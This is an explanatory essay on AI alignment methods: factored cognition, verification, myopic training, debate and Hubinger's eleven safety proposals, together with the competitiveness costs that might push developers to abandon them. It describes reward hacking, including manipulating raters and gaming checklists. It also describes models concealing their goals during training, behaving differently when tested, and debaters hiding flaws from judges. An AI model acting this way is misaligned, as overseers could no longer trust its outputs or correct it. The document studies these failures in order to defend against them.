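# The competitiveness costs of restrictive AI safety approaches, and the pressure to abandon them

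## Factorisation, verification and myopia as restrictions on AI systems

A restrictive safety approach limits how developers train or structure an AI system, or how the system may reason, in order to make it safer. Factorisation divides a task into subtasks, has separate people or copies of a model solve them with limited context, and then combines the answers. Verification establishes, by proof or systematic check, that a system or its output satisfies a stated property. Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate evaluation, so later rewards do not count towards it. A developer who accepts one of these limits gives up something that a rival may keep. This raises the questions of how much the limits reduce competitiveness and whether competition from unrestricted rivals would lead developers to abandon them.

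### Ordinary training

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text or other data and produces an output, and training adjusts the values to improve the outputs. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text. The resulting model often doesn't behave as they want a product to, so they train it further, commonly by reinforcement learning. The model acts, its behaviour receives a score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer, from human raters, or from a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences.

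Many tasks take several steps, and their success shows only at the end. Reinforcement learning handles this by passing credit backwards. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training adjusts the first action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a task has three steps, only the last earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The first step then receives credit of 0.81, although nothing good happened when the system took it.

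This backward flow lets a system find strategies that no person taught it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Go has an exact rule for who has won, but most useful work has no such rule, so designers reward a stand-in for what they want. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

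Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores high on the measured reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues classify these hacks by length. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering answer. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions, none of which would have earned the overall reward alone. Longer hacks are harder to catch, partly because an early action can spoil the evidence an overseer later uses to judge the rest.

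### Three ways to restrict a contract reviewer

Suppose a company wants an AI system to review a contract of several thousand pages. The system writes a checklist of points to examine, then works through the clauses, and a senior lawyer scores its report against the checklist. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses that score to train how the system writes the checklist as well as how it reviews the clauses. Easy points make a high score more likely, so training can favour easy checklists, even if the lawyer never notices that the hard questions are missing.

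**Factorisation.** The company could instead have a separate reader answer a narrow question about each section, and a coordinator combine the answers. No human can judge the whole review, which leads designers to use stand-in rewards, and splitting the work addresses that problem. Christiano and colleagues built a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. A human expert breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the replies into an answer that the model trains on. At first the model's replies are useless, so it can learn only what the expert answers unaided. Once it can handle simple questions, the expert can use it for slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. In the idealised limit this yields what Christiano calls HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", an enormous tree of humans who consult each other.

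Their own example, which is close to the contract, is the question of what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The expert never has to read the whole document if the question can be split into smaller ones that each depend on a small part of the text. But a contract's danger may lie in how a definition on page 12 changes a penalty on page 2,000, and readers who each see only one of those pages will miss it unless somebody thinks to ask about the connection.

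Amplification also restricts the trained model less than it may seem to, because it divides problems into subquestions only to produce training examples. The trained model can still treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Similarly, a company that uses separate readers for every new contract is more restricted than one that uses them only to train a single reviewer.

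With **verification**, the company names a property and demands a guarantee that the system has it. It might require that the system never clear a contract under which the company could owe more than ten million dollars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes what such a guarantee needs. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the contract example, the specification is the ten-million-dollar limit, and the world model has to cover the events that could trigger payments (late delivery, insolvency, a change of owner) and how the clauses determine the sums owed.

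The strongest certificate is a proof that covers every possible input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker ones, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. All of them hold only relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out currency collapses, the certificate does not cover them. A property such as "the contract is fair" is harder still to certify, because someone must first define fairness exactly.

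Testing can miss dangerous failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the conditions of use will resemble the conditions of testing. This assumption is weakest where it matters most, when an adversary is searching for bad inputs or when the system can detect a test and behave differently during it. Their position paper argues that guaranteed systems could remain competitive with unguaranteed ones, but it does not measure this.

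**Myopia.** The company could also keep the reviewer as a single, unverified system but change how it is rewarded. A lawyer scores the checklist when the system writes it, then scores each comment on each clause, and later scores never count towards earlier steps. This sets γ to zero in the formula above, leaving only r₁. The system then gains no advantage from writing an easy checklist, because the higher scores it makes possible later don't count towards the checklist's reward.

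A reviewer trained only on immediate results might never learn to plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add approval to the immediate reward, based on the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The lawyer gives the checklist a high mark because it looks likely to reveal the contract's real risks. The mark must not depend on what happens afterwards, because rewarding the checklist according to how the whole review turned out would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

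Feedback on individual steps is not enough to make training myopic. Process-based feedback rewards the steps of a solution, while outcome-based feedback rewards only the final result. But if training adds up the step rewards over the whole task, it can still reinforce an early step for setting up a later one. Myopia is also a matter of degree, since designers can credit each step with the rewards from only a fixed number of later steps.

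The word "myopic" can also describe the finished model. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls a model myopic if it determines its output by some fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic model. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, and a system may have picked up such behaviour elsewhere. Their method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. For example, a comment on clause 40 that merely sounds learned can still win the lawyer's approval.

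### Informed oversight

That last weakness points to a problem that all three restrictions share. A person or procedure has to judge what the system does, but may lack information the system used in making its choice. Informed oversight is supervision by an overseer with enough access to what the system knows and does to judge it. In the ideal case described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, the overseer knows everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always correctly endorses those outputs. Meeting both conditions would rule out misalignment, which the paper defines as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Because this is so demanding, much research aims to meet the conditions for one input and one output at a time.

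An overseer can be more intelligent than the agent it oversees and still not know enough to judge the agent's work. *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat, gives the example of a weaker agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over only part of its solution. The stronger overseer wants to reward partial answers that belong to some complete solution. It can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds do not match the fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment is sound. Similarly, if a contract reviewer reports that clause 40 can never trigger the penalty in clause 900, a more skilled lawyer may still have to retrace a long chain of definitions to know whether the report is right.

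Each restriction narrows this gap in a different way. Factorisation splits the work into questions small enough for the overseer to see the grounds for each answer. Verification lets the overseer check a certificate instead of judging the output unaided, although people must still judge whether the specification and the world model are right. Myopic training with approval limits what the system learns to do, rather than adding to what the overseer knows, by rewarding an action only if the overseer can see why it would help.

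Shah and colleagues suggest using a second AI system to point out flaws in a contract, so that a human needs to judge only the few lines in question. The overseer might also get the missing information by reading the first system's reasoning, if that reasoning were legible and complete. Developers would then have to keep it legible and complete, and this restriction would also make the system less competitive.

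### The alignment tax

As markovial explains in *Alignment Tax*, an aligned system may take more money, developer time and computation to build than an unaligned one, and it may perform worse. Researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax, or safety tax. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment would make the system useless, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. markovial expects the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

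According to the *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax in an April 2020 talk. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to do so or by coordinating groups of developers so that they can. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align faster than the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. If the tax is reduced far enough, developers need little goodwill to pay it.

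A single figure for the tax would hide differences that matter to a competitor, so it helps to keep four costs apart.

The most obvious disadvantage of these restrictions is the extra compute needed for training. In iterated amplification, building an answer from five subquestions requires five answers from the model and six decisions by the human or a model that imitates the human. Five of those decisions choose the subquestions, and the sixth combines the replies. Learning from existing answers requires none of these steps. However, a restriction can also save compute. Shah and colleagues note that feedback on each step gives more information about which steps were good, which can speed up learning.

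The more things people must write or judge, the more human labour a method needs. Myopic training needs a forecast for each step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a useful forecast might take a prediction market or a whole research project. Verification needs people who can specify the property to be verified, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. Amplification reduces this labour by training a model to imitate how an expert splits up questions, which is a simpler skill than answering them.

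Lower performance is the drawback that customers notice. An overseer who considered AlphaGo's 37th move a blunder would have trained the system not to play it, and Shah and colleagues warn that a naive form of myopic training could yield systems incapable of long-term planning. A myopic system will, almost by definition, earn less of the reward that ordinary training maximises, but part of that reward may come from reward hacking. For example, the contract reviewer with an honest checklist gives the company a better review despite getting a lower score.

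Higher running costs recur with every use and grow with each customer, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread that expense over all later use. Using a separate reader for each contract takes many model calls instead of one, and a clearance that requires a proof has to wait for the proof. AI monitors, which check a system's actions during use, add computation and delay, and Shah and colleagues also list problems with privacy, availability and complexity. They propose screening everything with a cheap monitor and passing only the doubtful cases to a more expensive one.

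Shah and colleagues want broad agreement on safety standards because competitive pressure might otherwise start a "race to the bottom". Under that pressure, developers may keep a restriction that makes training slightly more expensive but drop one that makes the product visibly worse. Developers can't abandon restrictions they never adopted, though, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most designs that limit how a system optimises, apart from myopic training with approval, had not been tested in frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems' risks too limited to justify its possible drawbacks. A developer who followed that advice would have left the method unused even without competitive pressure.

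## Scoring safety proposals on alignment and competitiveness

A safety method can put a developer at a disadvantage while it trains a system or after the system is finished. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced this distinction in 2020 when he compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He wanted proposals that were competitive as well as safe. Doing nothing is quite safe, he pointed out, because it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the danger from everyone else's systems. A competitive safe system could reduce that danger by showing others how to build one, helping with later safety research, or giving its builders a decisive advantage over their rivals.

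### Four questions

Hubinger judges each proposal on four criteria. The first is outer alignment, or whether we would like a model that actually pursued the training objective. The second is inner alignment, or whether training will produce a model that pursues this objective rather than some other goal that happens to earn good scores. The third is training competitiveness, or whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing its entire lead. The fourth is performance competitiveness, or whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

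He split competitiveness in two because he found it "a bit of a murky concept". The contract reviewer from the previous section shows why the split is useful. One company might spend ten times the usual amount on training and get an excellent reviewer. Another might cheaply train a reviewer that can only consider one clause at a time. More money or time would help the first company but not the second.

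The two costs can be hard to tell apart, because extra training usually improves a model and a weak product may just need more of it. The distinction matters most when performance levels off and no affordable amount of training closes the gap.

### Amplification with oversight

Imitative amplification is Hubinger's name for iterated amplification in which the model, M, learns by imitating the assisted human. The version he scores adds intermittent oversight, in which a human with access to an earlier model inspects M whenever there is a change in the model that M learns to imitate. The human uses transparency tools (methods for seeing how a model works internally) and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

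With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would imitate HCH, a tree of humans. Outer alignment therefore depends on whether that tree is aligned, which depends on who the humans are and what procedure they follow. Hubinger is fairly hopeful because the tree contains only humans, whose behaviour the developers can control.

Inner alignment is harder. A model might hide its real goals during training, and the inspections have to catch this before it learns to conceal the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the model that M was trained to imitate. But M may become stronger than the overseer if it finds a more compact way of doing the same work, and Hubinger considers such compression necessary for amplification to be training competitive. He suggests checking for myopia instead of looking for deception directly, since a myopic model would have no reason to deceive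 and myopia may be easier to verify.

On training competitiveness, he expects imitation of human language to be efficient enough for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The method could still become too expensive if models rarely pass inspection, because developers would have to fix the model or start again after each failure. Performance competitiveness depends on whether HCH could solve the hard problems people want advanced AI to solve.

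Two variants of amplification show how changing one score can affect the others. In relaxed adversarial training, developers train the model directly to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This takes more of the overseer's time but makes the model more likely to pass the overseer's assessment. It may also teach the model to look safe without being safe. In approval-based amplification, the model learns to maximise the human's approval instead of imitating the human's answers. Judging an answer is generally easier than writing one, so training may be more efficient. The model could also produce ideas that no human would have, or ideas that merely sound convincing. If the flaws take a long time to show, the system will look more competitive than it is.

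### Proposals that restrict the system's job

Two of the proposals limit what the system is used for. In one, microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data, and verify that it isn't optimising for anything. People then study what it has learned and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Hubinger thought powerful predictors would be competitive to train, citing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but he didn't know how expensive it would be to extract their knowledge. His main doubt was about performance, because better-informed humans might be enough for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but would not be enough for the many small ones where hiring a human costs too much.

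STEM AI trains a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people and is less able to trick them. Such a system might cure major illnesses or bring enormous economic gains. But it could not help align later systems, because its safety depends on not modeling humans. Hubinger worried that its discoveries would make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

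### Debate and reinforcement learning

In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Hubinger's version lets each debater question earlier versions of the other and search its internal workings for evidence of deception. Training by self-play had already worked in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, which suggested that debate might be competitive to train. But a computer can score those games far faster than people can judge debates. Developers could train a second model to predict the judges' verdicts, but that might create new safety problems.

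Debate has the strongest theoretical case on performance. Hubinger cites a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters, with cross-examination, could convince a judge with limited time of the right answer to any problem in NEXP. The comparable result for approval-based amplification covers only NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in a reasonable time, while NEXP is a much larger class in which even a solution may be too long to read. Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference may be very small.

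The last two proposals combine amplification with reinforcement learning. In one, the model learns to imitate the assisted human and also earns reward when the human does well at a task with its help. The extra reward makes training more informative and helps with long tasks, where imitation alone may struggle. The developer has to pay for running the task environment. Reward for long-term success also pushes the model away from myopia and may encourage it to manipulate the human. If developers gradually shift the weight back to imitation, the ideal end point is again HCH, with its abilities and limits.

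The other combination trains two models. A reinforcement-learning agent learns with few restrictions, while a question-answering model learns to help a human predict what the agent will do. The developers then discard the agent and deploy only the question-answering model. Training could take far fewer resources than other forms of amplification, or it could take more because there are two models to train. The agent could also do damage before the developers discard it, for example by influencing how the other model learns.

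### The verdicts

The table gives all eleven verdicts. Under the proposal in its first row, developers train an agent in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, then inspect the agent. Narrow reward modelling trains an agent on a model of human feedback for a single domain. Recursive reward modelling extends this to general tasks by having earlier models help people give the feedback.

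| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Depends on which behaviour wins in the environment | Probably misses deception | Could be very expensive | Depends on whether the environment rewards every job wanted |
| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Same as HCH | Depends on catching deception early | Likely good for cognitive work, if models pass inspection | Same as HCH |
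| Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Same as HCH | May prevent deception or teach concealment | More oversight, but models likelier to pass | Same as HCH |
| Approval-based amplification | Hard to guarantee | May reward fooling the human | Possibly more efficient than imitation | Above or below HCH |
| Microscope AI | Probably fails in the limit | Depends on telling prediction from optimisation | Good for prediction, unknown for extraction | Largest doubt |
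| STEM AI | Probably fails in the limit | Needs more than confinement to STEM | Depends on how hard STEM is to learn | Poor outside STEM |
| Narrow reward modelling | Hard to determine | Depends on a human overseer without AI help | Needs feedback, not demonstrations | Narrow systems only |
| Recursive reward modelling | Very open | May rule out the simplest myopia checks | Needs feedback; handles long tasks | May exceed HCH, unless models compete for control |
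| Debate | Depends on whether honesty wins | Hard to train debaters to detect deception | Self-play helps; human judging slows it | Strong in theory |
| Amplification with a reinforcement-learning objective | Same as HCH if training ends on imitation | Works against myopia | More informative training, extra environment cost | Same as HCH if training ends on imitation |
| Amplification alongside a reinforcement-learning agent | Same as HCH if training ends on imitation | Both models need oversight | Fewer restrictions, but two models | Same as HCH if training ends on imitation |

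These are Hubinger's judgements about his own versions of the proposals, and he warns that their inventors might describe them differently. He ran no experiments and gives no figures for compute, labour or lost performance. Many verdicts depend on conditions, so the table is more useful for identifying those conditions than for ranking the proposals.

Several of the table's competitiveness ratings also depend on what the AI will be used for, so a developer can't rely on them without knowing what it intends to sell. Amplification and microscope AI look promising if demand is mainly for help with research and strategic decisions, but poor if it is for robots with dexterous hands. STEM AI may be ideal for a company that designs medicines but useless to one that needs help overseeing its next model. Microscope AI might even have an advantage if customers pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker.

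Another weakness is that the two competitiveness scores can apply to different systems. Training competitiveness is about what a real team has the resources to train, while several of the judgments of performance competitiveness are about ideal systems with unlimited training. A proposal could therefore pass both tests and still fail in practice, if the version a team can train performs far worse than the ideal one.

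### What a lead can pay for

Hubinger does not say how long a "reasonable lead" is. A simple calculation relates the length of a lead to the cost of a method. Suppose a restriction multiplies the compute needed for a given level of performance by k, and every developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The restricted developer reaches the level that its rivals have today once its own compute has grown k-fold. That takes t years, where

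gᵗ = k, and so t = ln k / ln g

Christiano and colleagues found that amplification roughly doubled the compute needed for small algorithmic tasks, which gives k = 2. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If it grows fifteenfold, a rate that might be suitable if better algorithms count as extra compute, the delay is about three months. Both growth rates are assumptions, and the calculation is only illustrative.

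The answer is sensitive to g, which is hard to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5.0 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative. Growth between the two is about 3.9 times a year, and at that rate doubling the compute would mean a delay of six months. But Epoch's figure for GPT-5, which was released a month after Grok 4, is only 6.6 × 10²⁵, also labelled speculative. Measured from GPT-4 to GPT-5, growth is about 1.6 times a year and the delay is seventeen months. GPT-5 nevertheless scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index of capabilities, so compute alone does not reliably show which developer is ahead.

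Faster growth shortens the delay, but the restricted system still has only 1/k of the compute it would need to match its rivals. The delay stays constant only if k does. If dividing up harder tasks wastes more compute, k rises as systems improve, and the developer falls further behind. The developer could avoid the delay by outspending its rivals, if it can find the money and the chips. The formula does not apply to a method with a performance ceiling, because waiting will not raise the ceiling.

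### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

A model's tenure in first place can understate its developer's lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI replaced it with o1, so the company held first place for 194 consecutive days, although neither model led for 100. Tenure can also overstate a lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later. Epoch still counted GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader, though the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Because Epoch sets no minimum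 margin, a rival can also end a tenure with an increase too small to be meaningful.

A better measure of a lead is the time a follower takes to reach the same level. Epoch estimated this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model's score must exceed the older frontier score.

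Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, and that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On cybersecurity, Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Epoch also found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

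Solving the formula for k gives k = gᵗ, the compute multiple that would use up the entire lead.

| Length of lead | Compute growing 5× a year | Compute growing 15× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 4.9 |

On these assumptions, a method that doubles training compute would use up a four-month lead at the slower rate of growth and leave about a month of it at the faster rate. Part of a seven-month lead would remain at either rate. But a developer has to measure its lead over its closest unrestricted rival, which may be another leading company rather than a maker of open models. If that rival is about seven weeks behind, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, the method can increase training compute by only about a fifth to two-fifths before the lead is gone. Any further restriction would have to fit within whatever lead remains.

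### The 2023 revision

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) took its two kinds of competitiveness from a 2021 essay by Hubinger, but renamed them and changed how each is tested. "Training rationale competitiveness" became implementation competitiveness, and "training goal competitiveness" became performance competitiveness. A proposal fails on implementation if it is significantly harder to carry out than competing alternatives, for instance because it needs more compute or data. It fails on performance if other AI systems would easily outcompete the result. Both tests compare a proposal directly with its rivals, whereas the earlier test of training allowed for a lead and the earlier test of performance referred to a list of jobs.

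Hubinger and colleagues apply these standards to their own proposal. Developers would ask a language model to predict what a careful human researcher would write, then use the predicted text as research. For safety, they would have it predict only humans, because other AI systems might be malicious.

The proposal scores well on implementation, because developers at the time already used most of their language model compute to train models to predict text. The extra work is choosing prompts carefully. But if the usual further training turned the model into something other than a predictor, developers would have to stop or substantially change that training, which would make them less competitive. The proposal might also require transparency tools. Hubinger and colleagues reply that every other safe approach using language models would need the same tools. If so, needing them wouldn't put the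 proposal at a disadvantage to those approaches, but an unrestricted rival may skip them.

The restriction limits the system's performance to what some group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "max human" level and accept that the method stops working above it. They hope that the first models to transform society will fall below this level, and that developers can use them to align the stronger models that follow.

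Even below the ceiling, predicting humans may waste some of a model's ability. Language models often do better when they work through a problem in steps, but a person would choose steps that suit people. Models have different strengths and weaknesses, so they can handle some of those steps poorly. Developers could tell the imagined researcher to divide the work to suit an AI, but the model might then infer that the text it is predicting comes from a world full of AI systems, and begin to predict those instead. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem for the method's competitiveness.

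## Theoretical arguments about the cost of factorisation and myopia

Iterated amplification relies on people to divide up problems at every stage, so it can compete only if they can break hard tasks into easy ones without losing much in the process. Myopic training requires a human overseer to judge how useful an action will be before seeing its consequences.

### The tree and its cost

In HCH, a person has a short time, say fifteen minutes, to answer a question. That is too little for a hard question, but the person can ask other people subquestions, and they also have fifteen minutes each and can ask subquestions of their own. HCH can solve a hard problem only if people can keep dividing it until each piece is easy enough for one person to answer in fifteen minutes.

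In *Debate update*, their 2020 report on debate research, Barnes and Christiano give a more careful version of this claim, the factored cognition hypothesis. They think it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps a very long one, with steps that a human could each follow. This is roughly equivalent to claiming that a large HCH tree could work out the answer. The argument need not resemble the model's own reasoning, which may use shortcuts that no human understands.

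Suppose each person asks five subquestions and the questions pass down six levels. The bottom level has 5⁶ = 15,625 people, and the levels above it have another 3,906. If each person works for fifteen minutes, a single answer takes almost 4,900 hours of work. A seventh level would add 78,125 people.

Amplification trains a single model to imitate this whole tree without ever building it. As Beth Barnes explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment research, each round of training adds one level to the tree that the model imitates.

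With five subquestions, each training example requires five model answers per round, however deep the imitated tree is. Six rounds of 10,000 examples would take 300,000 answers, about as many as fifteen complete trees. The developers can then discard the scaffolding because the finished model answers a new question in one call, so factorisation adds computation only during training.

The saving depends on trusting the intermediate models. Suppose the final answer is right only if all 15,625 answers at the bottom are right, and each has an independent one in ten thousand chance of being wrong. The final answer is then right only 21% of the time. Errors matter much less if the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold if a few of them were wrong.

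### Knowledge that does not divide

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. HCH suits the first kind. As an example of the second, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will become messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can rightly be 90% confident of far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument a layperson could check step by step.

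Hubinger's 2020 comparison left open whether HCH could do the jobs people want from advanced AI. In a later discussion he said that HCH was probably not dangerous but probably not capable enough either. One remedy he suggested is imitative generalisation, in which the system looks for the hypothesis h that maximises

P_HCH(h) × P(data | h)

The first factor is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the second is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. The humans only have to judge whether a proposed pattern is plausible and no longer have to derive every pattern themselves, but the developers now have to run a search through hypotheses.

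John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked factorisation more broadly in 2022, in what he warned was a one-sided rant. He regards HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Most people in real bureaucracies try to help, he argues, but it is still hard to coordinate them and to draw clean boundaries between their jobs. For example, a business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it. Wentworth also cites trials by the research organisation Ought, in which people worked on puzzles in relays and made little cumulative progress.

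An engineer in the discussion gave a reason why such divisions fail. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away once the team realised that the customer needed something slightly different. He said ten people could design a better product than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the whole. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. HCH resembles this second arrangement because it relies on many people who each have only a few minutes.

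Wentworth adds that a large tree may select for persuasive messages, even if everyone in it means well. Somebody far down might ignore the question and send back an urgent warning for the person at the top. If the warning is convincing, each person passes it up, whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the ones people find hardest to ignore reach the top.

Wei Dai, another participant, replied that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organisations to people's conflicting interests, which HCH removes by filling the tree with copies of one person. Wentworth answered that people with the same goal still don't know how much a task would burden somebody else. A third participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic whose members trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules, because they had no easy way to tell each other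 how much an activity would burden them. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped.

Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, gave a reason to expect AI systems to do better than human organisations. An organisation must teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas copies of one model can all use an elaborate procedure that the designers work out once. Wentworth accepted this point. Shah had also noted that a hundred rounds of amplification, with two subquestions each, would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, but Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

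Wentworth's examples are good evidence that dividing work loses context, but they don't show that the loss is always large. He accepts that markets and production lines divide work well. He objects that a general alignment strategy needs almost every subproblem to divide well, because a single one that doesn't can ruin the result. A company that sells contract reviews only needs contracts to divide well. But an unrestricted rival can divide the work only where that helps, so a requirement to divide everything gives the restricted company no performance advantage to offset the lost context.

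### Debate and hidden flaws

Debate may take less work because it follows a single branch of the tree. One debater supports an answer with five subclaims, the opponent attacks the one that looks wrong, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. After six levels, the judge checks one small claim instead of 15,625.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge can check which version is installed without reading the rest of the change.

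This works only if the opponent can find the flaw in an argument. Early proofs of what debate can achieve assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always do so. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

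They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can feasibly find its factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. A dishonest debater argues that it has no factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range and hide the error in an ever smaller part of the argument.

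The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails only when A is true. The debater can split each assertion in a similar way, and n rounds produce 2ⁿ statements of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, an opponent who can only guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

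A judge can't simply reject long arguments, since honest ones may look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases one side says the argument is sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano published two partly expanded honest arguments, each already with around thirty claims. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

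They conclude that debate can save only a limited amount of work. It can still verify arguments too long for an unaided human, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They had hoped to supervise problems in the very large complexity class NEXP, but with realistic debaters they expect to reach only MA, in which a checker can read the whole proof in a reasonable time, using random numbers if necessary. A developer with enough compute to check every step could drop the debate and have the model write out the complete argument.

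Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Barnes explained that developers can't always tell whether an answer came from a good division or a bad one without unpacking the entire tree. In the six-level example, they would have to work through the 15,625 questions at the bottom each time they needed to be sure. Amplification therefore saves this work only for questions where developers can trust the model's intermediate answers.

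### Paying for uncertainty instead of flaws

An earlier protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoided hidden flaws by requiring debaters to write out the full argument, which lost most of the saving. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid hidden flaws while keeping the saving. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and predicts whether its probability is too high or too low.

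The prover and estimator repeat this on the chosen subclaim. In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous one. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human.

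Suppose a dishonest prover offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a one in five chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.2. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to 0.04. The prover can't gain much from a flaw that it can't locate either, and the estimator never has to find it.

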